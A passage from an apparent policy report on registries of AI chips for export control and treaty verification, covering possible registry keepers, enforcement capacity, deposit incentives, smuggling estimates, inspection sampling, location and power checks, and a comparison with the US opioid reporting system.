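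The case of Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, shows how awkward this can be. When Johari announced the disclosure plan, he said the government did not plan to investigate allegations that Speedmatrix had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. Within two weeks, he said the relevant agencies were verifying the matter and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Megaspeed says it takes US export law extremely seriously. Johari may well have been right about the law, but if his ministry alone kept the registry, other governments would wonder about the ministry's motives.

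Adam Jones's 2024 proposal would have an international non-profit keep the registry, which would avoid the conflicts of interest that a seller or host would have. Jones calls the non-profit the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD). Manufacturers would register each chip electronically when they made it. Buyers and sellers would open accounts, prove who they were and who controlled them, and report each transfer within a set period, such as seven days. Verifying a company once, when it opens its account, would avoid repeating the check at every sale.

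OHGOOD would have no legal power to make anyone open an account, so Jones relies on a treaty, national laws or pressure through the supply chain to do that. A non-profit could run the database quite well if the US government required chip designers to use it, but it would then depend on one government, much as BIS does. If Nvidia and four hyperscalers funded the registry, it would also be hard to convince anyone that it was independent of them.

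An international body is the keeper most likely to earn the trust of both sides of an agreement, but it would probably take the longest to set up. It would still need national authorities to force companies to report, because an international official can't fine a server maker in Taiwan or get a search warrant in Johor.

### What BIS could handle

BIS is the only one of the five already collecting reports on individual deliveries, so its capacity matters most in the short run. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. For 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. A bill released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 12 November would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the final figure may differ.

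GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. Officials described increases for 2027 totaling roughly 450 positions, so BIS probably had about 630 in 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of the agency, told a House committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million, and that its resources were "spread too thin". Officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration wanted 669 positions for the unit and 65 enforcement officials stationed abroad, up from 25.

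A rough calculation suggests that BIS would have enough staff to read a registry's reports if it gets the 57 new analysts it requested in its 2027 budget. In late 2026, Nvidia's customers other than hyperscalers were spending enough to buy almost 900,000 B300s a quarter, or 3.6 million a year. If the average sale were 500 chips, that would make 7,200 first sales a year. At four hours each, reading the reports would take 28,800 hours a year, the work of about 18 analysts.

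Visiting the sites would be much harder. If half of those sales were to sites outside the United States, and one official could visit 100 sites a year, visiting each new site once would take 36 officials who did nothing else. BIS had 25 abroad, and they also have to watch aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else on the control lists. BIS would therefore use a registry mainly to choose which few sites to visit.

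The agency would also have to build the database. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, written before the latest increases, said that BIS relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008 that couldn't handle the applications it was already receiving. At the time, one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

More money will not necessarily fix this, because the 2027 budget request is mostly for enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 290 new special agents in the request and finds no mention of the backlog of licence applications. The Commerce Secretary told Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. That argument doesn't work for a clerk who corrects addresses in a database, even though the agents would depend on those addresses. GAO found that BIS had no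 long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole agency in 2016. A registry needs steady staffing for as long as the chips are useful, so one year of high funding would not be enough.

### National records and a central inspectorate

States could share the work without giving any one of them the whole registry. Each state would record the chips on its territory, using its own laws to make owners report them. It would send regular declarations in a common format to a central inspectorate, which would compare them, ask states to explain differences, and inspect a sample of sites. If a state refused to explain a difference, the inspectorate would tell the other members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees nuclear material in broadly this way.

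The shared arrangement would solve the earlier problem of the 3,000 chips that went from Malaysia to Germany while BIS's reports still showed them in Malaysia. Malaysia would declare the export, Germany would declare the import, and the inspectorate would match the two declarations. If Germany declared nothing, the inspectorate would know within one reporting period that the chips were missing and whom to ask first.

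A state could still leave chips out of its declaration. The comparison would reveal this only if another state declared sending them, so the states that make and export chips have to take part. Chips that a state makes for itself would show up only through inspections or the checks on memory and packaging.

Al Ramiah and colleagues adapted these ideas to chips in 2025. Makers of powerful AI chips would register their factories and report their output, technical specifications and sales to an international technical body. A working group drawn from agencies such as the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission's trade department, and the governments of the main chip-producing countries would decide which chips were covered. The body would flag suspicious patterns but leave export controls to national governments, which would use the flags when deciding on licences, investigations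 and sanctions. Regional groups of states could verify reports locally and coordinate inspections.

For chip-making equipment and components, the same paper takes the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as models. For the chip registry, it suggests a body more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of governments that coordinate their export rules. Neither has inspectors, so members largely take one another's reports on trust. That might be good enough for allies trying to stop smuggling, but rivals who had agreed to limit their training runs would want inspectors.

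Belfield proposed leaving the trade rules to the Secure Chips Agreement and creating a separate International AI Agency to set standards and check that states followed them. States would have a continuing reason to cooperate because newer chips would soon overtake any they stockpiled. But Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could run a good registry for its members and still be of little use for an agreement between the United States and China.

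The two sides might have to start smaller. Each could keep its own registry, declare a total to the other, and let a joint team check a few sites the other side picked. The IAEA took a long time to get even to routine inspections. Its model agreement on them dates from the early 1970s, by Belfield's count thirteen years after the agency was founded.

### Levels of access

The keeper can show different readers different information. Jones describes four levels of access, from letting a state see only the chips on its own territory to letting anyone read the register. The next table lists what each group of readers would need, based on the purposes that different proposals give for a registry.

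| Reader | What it needs to see | What for |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Owners, sites and serial numbers within its jurisdiction | Investigating diversion, supervising its own developers |
| Treaty members | Totals for each state, trade between members, and full entries for inspectors at sampled sites | Verifying a limit on training |
| Vetted researchers | Detailed entries, under supervision and for an approved project | Finding errors, studying who holds compute |
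| The public | Totals by country, and possibly by large owner | Holding governments and companies to account |

Any registry would give at least one state access, since a government could pass a law to get the same information from its own companies. Access for only one state is too little to detect diversion, as Malaysia found. When chips cross a border, the exporting and importing states both need to see the entry for them. They don't need to show it to anyone else, but a company buying used servers would benefit from a serial-number search. The search could return only whether someone had reported the chip lost or stolen.

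To find out who could train the largest models, a government would also need to count the chips each owner holds abroad. Other states would have to share more than they would for a smuggling inquiry, and some may refuse to tell the US government how much compute their companies have. An agreement between rival states requires both sides to see the totals, but an inspectorate could keep the serial numbers and exact sites to itself until it needed them for an inspection.

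Vetted researchers could do work that the registry's keeper lacks the staff or motive to do. They might notice, for example, that a government's own laboratories rarely reported retired chips. Jones compares this with supervised access to census and health records, where researchers apply with a particular question and a committee decides whether to grant access.

Jones would start from full publication and justify any exceptions. A public register would make it harder to hide large stocks of chips and would let anyone study who controls compute. A government that secretly altered an entry would also risk discovery. Jones points out that the public can already look up which organisations hold blocks of internet addresses and where the world's nuclear reactors are. Publishing totals for the largest owners might not reveal much, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of those totals.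 Smaller owners would lose far more privacy, and a list of sites could help thieves.

Neither detecting diversion nor a treaty requires publishing the registry. The case for publishing depends on whether people trust the keeper. If a single government holds the registry and can use it against its critics or its companies' competitors, publishing at least the totals would give outsiders some check on that government. Malaysia has not settled this question. The Straits Times reported that officials wanted the US list to create records in a "public registry", while Tan thought the immediate priority should be a confidential reporting channel.

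### Making it worth reporting

Possible registry keepers have different ways to make companies report. A designer can refuse to sell or repair chips, BIS can impose fines, and a host government can withhold permission to operate. Johari told data-centre operators not to operate in Malaysia if they would not follow US rules. An international body has to ask its members to use one of these measures on its behalf.

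Fines are the most familiar enforcement method. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to Kessler. Jones would scale penalties to the offence and the company's size, from a warning letter for a small firm's late report to large fines or criminal charges for a multinational that deliberately hid chips. Without the lighter penalties, a company that found a mistake in its own records might not report it.

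Refusing to supply chips hurts companies that plan to keep buying, so a wrong registry entry could stop a company from expanding. The registry's keeper would need to show the chips' owner the entry and give the owner a chance to correct it before anyone stopped a shipment. It would also be safer if the keeper did not decide on bans alone.

Jones suggests a refundable deposit that would pay owners to keep their entries up to date. When a designer had a chip made, it would pay about 5 per cent of the chip's price into a fund, and would presumably add this to the buyer's price. The fund would return the money in five equal yearly payments, each going to the chip's registered owner at the time.

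The deposit on a $31,000 H100 would be $1,550, and each payment would be $310. For the cloud company's 10,000 chips, the deposit would be $15.5 million, and the company would get back $3.1 million after each of the first two years. If it then sold 3,000 chips, the payments would be split as follows.

| Years | Registered owner | Chips | Payment each year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Cloud company | 10,000 | $3.1 million | $6.2 million |
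| 3 to 5 | Cloud company | 7,000 | $2.17 million | $6.51 million |
| 3 to 5 | New owner | 3,000 | $0.93 million | $2.79 million |

The new owner would gain $2.79 million by registering the purchase, even if no inspector ever visited. That incentive is useful because buyers of used chips may have no further dealings with the original seller. The honest cloud company would lose only the use of its money while it waited. If it borrowed at 8 per cent and kept all 10,000 chips, the delay would cost it about $3.1 million in today's money, or 1 per cent of the purchase price. A start-up with little cash would find that cost harder to bear.

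The scheme would do less against smugglers. In the Malaysian case, 2,400 H100s were worth $120 million, so the deposit would have been $6 million. A buyer in China who badly wanted the chips could have paid that much more. The shell company might also have kept collecting the payments after the chips had left, unless the fund required proof that it still had them. Jones would use random checks, with the owner forfeiting part of the deposit if the entry was wrong. If the fund did require proof and nobody claimed the first $1.2 million payment, officials would know to investigate the last registered owner, but only after a year, and the machines in the Malaysian case left within weeks.

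Jones argues that a deposit would be easier to set up than a treaty because it needs cooperation at only one stage of the supply chain. But the amounts would be very large. If four-fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was for chips, a 5 per cent deposit would have brought in about $4.3 billion in three months. At that rate, the fund would hold about $50 billion once yearly repayments equalled yearly deposits. Interest of 4 per cent would bring in $2 billion a year, more than eight times BIS's 2026 budget. That would easily pay for a registry, but a small non-profit would also have to manage the fund, and governments would probably want a say in who ran it.

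## How would missing or false entries be found?

Officials can find missing or false entries only by comparing the registry with something else, such as another company's records or the chips themselves. An entry might be missing because someone sold the chips before the registry existed, or it might name a shell company instead of the person who controls it. An owner might have resold the chips without reporting it, or the chips might have stayed in the same rack while a different company started using them. Court cases and press investigations include examples of all these problems, although many of the allegations are unproven.

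### What the records left out

Sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies show how a large stock of unrecorded chips can build up. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to sell AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025, but in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule. Some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

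Exporters who thought they needed no licence didn't apply for one, so BIS had no application naming the buyer's ultimate parent. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone abroad without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a guess of hundreds of thousands, which a single unnamed source gave to the South China Morning Post. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. A new registry would have to get the missing details from these owners.

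Missing records of chips sold before the registry began would matter less each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total computing power of all AI chips grew at the same rate and nobody retired any chips, those sold before the registry began would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year and 16 per cent after two.

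A sales invoice would correctly name the cloud company Megaspeed as the buyer but omit facts such as who ultimately owns it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China.

The whereabouts of some of Megaspeed's chips are also in dispute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed machines containing the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at various sites. The public record doesn't show where the other 50,000 were. They could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not catalogue, and Epoch's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

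Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). US exports to them now require a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). A week earlier, the Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges against the company.

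Prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. The indictment specifically claims that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The sales records showed the delivery to the front company, but no record available to BIS showed the resale. According to the indictment, the front company did not have room to store or use all the servers it was buying. An official who had known the size of its premises might have questioned the orders earlier. No court has tested these claims yet.

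Sometimes the holder of restricted chips is found before the companies that supplied them. A Chinese company pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a $14 million bank loan, and the loan filing included the serial number. Bloomberg looked the number up in a public warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). It is still unknown which companies came between the two and whether the US government authorised the shipment. Gigabyte says it complies with the law. A registry with serial numbers would have shown at least the last reported owner.

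A chip can also get a new user without moving. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems linked to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. At about $3.5 million each, these were probably racks of 72 chips, which would make nearly 32,000 chips. The order amended an agreement to supply computing power, so the customer would use the chips without owning them. The records do not identify the end users, or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely or whether any hardware reached China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. An ownership registry could have recorded these machines accurately without showing who used them, which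 is what US officials most wanted to know.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which may be just as important for training models.

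Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate sellers. Indictments and press investigations together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share assumed to have been detected. Suppose that 200,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents did reach China. If investigators had found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total would be 250,000, but if they had found only 10 per cent, it would be 2 million. Epoch's central guess is about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also rests largely on the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, which account for almost nine-tenths of the computing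 power in Epoch's list of diversion cases and could both look very different after a trial.

For its second estimate, Epoch multiplied an estimated number of grey-market sellers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by an estimated volume for each, then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The median was about 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first estimate. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the estimate based on diversion cases because some of those cases include specific quantities.

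The resale method builds on Grunewald and Fist's work for CNAS. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock said they had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS (2025) estimated that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. A seller might well exaggerate, and two sellers might advertise the same chips.

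The next table compares Epoch's figures with the CNAS estimate for 2024 and an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets give 90 per cent ranges.

| Quantity | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100 equivalents, total | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

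The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed some of its assumptions about sellers. Most of the difference in H100 equivalents comes from Epoch's view that smugglers had moved to newer, faster chips.

Counting only documented chips gives a far smaller number. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. Chips are hard to count largely because a customs form for a server doesn't have to identify the chips inside.

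### Matching output, sales and holdings

The registry's operator could find some missing chips without site visits if every company reported its chip holdings as of the same date and the operator compared each step in the supply chain with the next.

| Comparison | Higher figure | Lower figure | Explained by records | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry output and designer's sales | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 30,000 in stock | 10,000 |
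| Designer's sales and buyers' receipts | 960,000 | 940,000 | 15,000 in transit | 5,000 |
| Buyers' receipts and declared holdings | 940,000 | 925,000 | 12,000 lost or scrapped | 3,000 |

An official would ask the designer about the 10,000 chips, the designer and its customers about the 5,000, and the owners about the 3,000. If the operator compared only the first and last figures, it would know that 18,000 chips were unexplained but not whom to ask first. The gap in Megaspeed's chips belongs in the last row. If Megaspeed had declared only the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued, an official with the import records would have noticed the gap at once.

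Matching is much less effective if everyone involved gives the same false account. The Malaysian shell company in the earlier smuggling case could have confirmed its purchase of 2,400 chips and kept reporting that it held all of them after they left for China, and its figures would still have balanced.

Totals can also balance by accident. If one company counts 3,000 leased chips that their owner has also declared, and another hides 3,000, the errors cancel out. Serial numbers would reveal the duplicates. Without them, even careful analysts count chips twice. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100 equivalents too many because it hadn't subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The error was 5 per cent of the world total, but it was larger than Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China.

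Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price in the shell-company case. Epoch calls the pattern consistent with smuggling. The data don't support a much stronger conclusion, because importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. A server that left Malaysia for Hong Kong and then continued to Shanghai could therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. A registry could match the actual shipments by chip and date.

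### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check whether declared chips exist by visiting a site, reading their serial numbers and switching some of them on. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately, without new hardware, if owners let them in. They also propose installing cameras to detect chips leaving between visits, since an inspection only shows what was there that day.

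As with audits of designers' sales, a random sample can be enough. Suppose a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* entries at random from the list. The chance that any one of these chips is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that all of them are present is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

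If 5 per cent of entries are missing, 59 random checks give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The required sample grows quickly as the missing share falls.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the missing share *f* is small, an inspector needs about 3 divided by *f* checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, so a share one-tenth as large needs about ten times as many checks. A small site needs slightly fewer. If 10 of 200 chips are missing, 51 checks are enough instead of 59, because each chip the inspector rules out raises the chance that the next check finds a missing one.

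A large discrepancy is easy to confirm. If Megaspeed had declared all 136,000 chips and 50,000 of them were missing, checking seven chips at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors would have needed to choose the seven themselves and visit the declared sites before anyone could move other chips there.

If an inspector finds all 59 chips in the sample, this shows only that a gap of 5 per cent or more would probably have been detected. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing is missing. If 100 chips were missing from a site with 10,000, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them only about 45 per cent of the time.

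The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If a copied label or a dead board fools the inspector half the time, *f* in effect falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the required sample grows from 59 to 119. A cryptographic check of the chip's identity would bring the required sample back down.

Honest mistakes can look like deliberate gaps. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong because technicians forgot to report replacing a chip, a sample of 598 will include about six such errors, and an inspector looking for a deliberate gap of 0.5 per cent has to investigate all of them. Companies with tidy records take less work to inspect, so the registry's operator has a good reason to help owners correct small errors early.

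### Choosing where to look

The simple formula can badly overstate the chance of finding a gap if the missing chips are concentrated at a few sites. Suppose 100 sites each declare 1,000 chips, and 5 per cent of all the declared chips are missing. To save on travel, inspectors pick three sites at random and check 20 chips at each, or 60 in total. If every site is missing 50 chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. But if five sites are empty and the rest are complete, they will find a gap only if they visit one of the five, which has a 14 per cent chance of happening.

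Inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 100 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one. Checking 59 chips picked at random from the whole list would give the same chance, but it would save no travel because those chips would be spread over about 45 sites. Empty sites are the more realistic pattern for smuggling, because a smuggler usually moves a whole shipment. Inspectors should probably visit many sites and check a few chips at each.

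Random checks across the whole world would be a poor way to find individual smuggling schemes. Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025 is about 2.3 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If the registry had listed all the smuggled chips at their original destinations, checking 129 chips at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But a single scheme involving 2,400 chips is only 0.012 per cent of the total, so finding one of its chips with the same probability would take about 25,000 checks.

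It makes sense to concentrate checks on the buyers most likely to be missing chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 implies that about one in ten of the Nvidia chips sold to smaller buyers may have ended up in China. If that is right, 29 random checks among those buyers would probably find a missing chip. If the low end of their range is right and the share is closer to one in a hundred, it would take about 300. Officials should still choose some sites at random, because smugglers could otherwise learn which buyers attract attention and set up companies that look different.

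### Undeclared sites

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal a site that an owner left off the list. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at one site and keeps 10,000 more at a site it doesn't declare. All the declared chips are present, so *f* = 0 and the chance of finding a gap is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0, however many chips the inspectors examine.

If the company bought the hidden chips after the registry began, the sellers' reports should add up to 20,000 and reveal the problem. If it bought them earlier, or if the factory never reported making them, officials would need evidence from outside the registry. Ansari notes that infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart also suggest interviews and whistleblower programmes, since people have to build and run the site.

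They don't think governments should rely on finding secret sites, because covert data centres may be hard to spot and a developer could link several small ones for a single training run. They would start by counting chips at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then track them. This is a strong argument for starting a registry early, because the owner of any chip sold before the registry starts could later keep it at an undeclared site without contradicting anyone's report.

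### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification, which times a chip's reply to a query, could save inspectors many visits. The signal travels both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the measured time. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the chip takes time to respond.

Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A slow network might therefore cause a chip that is where its owner reported to fail the test, but delaying a reply cannot help a distant chip pass. The test also limits the use of a relay in Malaysia to forward the query to a chip in China. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a server in Kuala Lumpur that required a reply within 10 milliseconds would reject it. If a poor connection forced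 the verifier to allow 20 milliseconds, the permitted radius would be 3,000 kilometres and the relay might pass.

Servers in several cities can narrow down a chip's location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But they could not reliably show whether it is in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. Moving a chip 30 kilometres across that border adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip, less than the normal variation on many networks.

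Scher and Thiergart think the method's main security problem is that someone could steal the private key that signs the chip's replies. They think the method probably requires newly made chips with better protection, or a second processor attached to existing chips. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would therefore do little for chips already in use.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, broken or stored in a warehouse. The registry's operator would have to set a deadline for an explanation and send an inspector if none came. The check doesn't identify the chip's owner, so it detects resale abroad much better than resale to a nearby buyer.

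### What power data can show

A data centre's electricity use gives officials a rough idea of whether its declared number of chips is plausible. Scher and Thiergart put the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. A site that draws 13 megawatts could therefore be running 10,000 H100s.

It could also be running very different numbers of AI chips:

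| What is drawing the 13 megawatts | AI chips at the site |
|---|---|
| H100s at full load | 10,000 |
| H100s whose average draw is 60 per cent of the maximum | About 16,700 |
| H100s at full load for half the power, ordinary servers for the rest | 5,000 |
| A chip that needs twice as much power, at full load | 5,000 |
| H100s at full load, plus 4,000 unplugged in a storeroom | 14,000 |

Ansari points out that power use doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm. Such a test could also miss some training. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which would barely register on a large data centre's bill. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 115 H100s use.

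Power data are more useful for finding declarations that can't be right. If a company claims to be running 10,000 H100s at full load but the site draws only 3 megawatts, most of the chips must be idle or somewhere else. If it declares 500 chips and the site draws 13 megawatts, an official should ask what else is using the power. A sudden fall of several megawatts might also reveal, weeks before the next inspection, that a large shipment of chips has left. Chip counts and power use, which Malaysia's disclosure plan combines, are therefore more useful together than separately.

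### Finding the real owner and user

Physical checks don't help much when the chips are in the right place but the registry lists the wrong owner or user. The next table compares what each check can find.

| Check | Chips sold before the registry | Hidden owner | Unreported resale | Changed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Only if old invoices survive | Not if everyone gives the same name | Yes, if the buyer or a customs office reports it | No |
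| Site inspection | Yes, at sites inspectors know about | Rarely | Yes, if the chips have left | Sometimes, from contracts on site |
| Location verification | Only if the chip supports it | No | Yes, if the chip has left the region | No |
| Power data | May point to an unknown site | No | Only if many chips leave | No |
| Audit of cloud bills | No | Sometimes, from who pays | No | Yes, for direct customers |
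| Company and bank records | Sometimes | Yes, if countries share them | Sometimes, from payments | Sometimes |

Cloud companies already keep much of the information that would reveal a change of user, because their billing records show which chips each customer used and for how many hours. Ansari rates the use of these records as possible now, but each provider has only its own, and companies that run their own chips may have no bills at all. An auditor could compare a cloud company's largest bills with the customers in the registry. If a customer resold the computing power, the auditor could then check that customer's own billing records.

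The customer checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in November 2026 should produce better information about owners and users. But a supplier can ask for a share register and still not know whether a shareholder is acting for someone else. Officials can compare company registers, tax files and bank transfers, often from several countries. Even after a detailed study of corporate data, C4ADS could say only that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

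Finding a discrepancy may also be much quicker than resolving it. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, but The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore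 company*.

A registry would have given officials the sales records without a special request, and could have linked each shipment to any permission behind it. It would not necessarily have shortened the 18 months between the request for records and the blacklisting. During such a dispute, the registry should mark the entries as contested and keep both sides' figures. If the operator replaced 136,000 with 86,000, the totals would balance again, and nobody reading the registry would know that 50,000 chips were still unexplained.

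## Do registries of other controlled goods work?

Advocates of AI registries often cite the registries of dangerous goods that governments have kept for decades. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) argues that registries already work in other industries, and points to US lists of medicines, nuclear products and dangerous germs. But its examples mostly describe what each registry collects, which doesn't show that the registry prevents harm. Two systems with long histories give better evidence. The US record of opioid sales resembles a national chip registry, and international nuclear accounting resembles the kind that a treaty would need.

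### Opioid sales

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). A 1970 law requires companies that make or distribute the most tightly controlled medicines to report what they hold, acquire and pass on. According to DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*, the system tracks these drugs from the factory to the hospital or pharmacy, and investigators use the totals to look for diversion.

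ARCOS records stop at the pharmacy and don't include sales to patients (DEA 2019). Separate state databases record prescriptions, but when the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the system in 2019, some states let DEA see them only with a subpoena or search warrant, and Vermont didn't let law enforcement see them at all. A chip registry that recorded only owners would have a similar gap, because the customers who rent chips would appear only in cloud companies' billing records.

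About 1,100 companies reported to ARCOS in 2017. After going to court to get ARCOS records, The Washington Post found in 2019 that six companies had distributed three-quarters of the 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012. AI chip design is even more concentrated, but six distributors are few enough for an agency to watch closely.

Even so, DEA was slow to respond to the growth in opioid abuse and didn't make good use of its data or its strongest powers, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Opioid overdoses killed about 3 in every 100,000 Americans in 2000 and 15 in 2017. ARCOS could not have prevented all of these deaths, because a growing share came from heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which don't pass through licensed distributors.

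Some of the failure came from poor data. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA waited a full year for complete figures before it identified suspicious buyers. This meant it could not identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, found in more than 20 brands. One of the nine was tramadol, which Florida medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses.

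A second database was much worse. Manufacturers and distributors must tell DEA about suspicious orders, which the rules define as orders of unusual size or frequency, or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. DEA set up a central file for these reports in 2008. About 1,400 companies had to report, but the file held reports from only eight, because the others sent theirs to local offices and nobody uploaded them. The local offices couldn't find the reports when the inspector general asked for them. The rules also didn't require a company to say why it thought an order was suspicious.

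### Why the records did not lead to action

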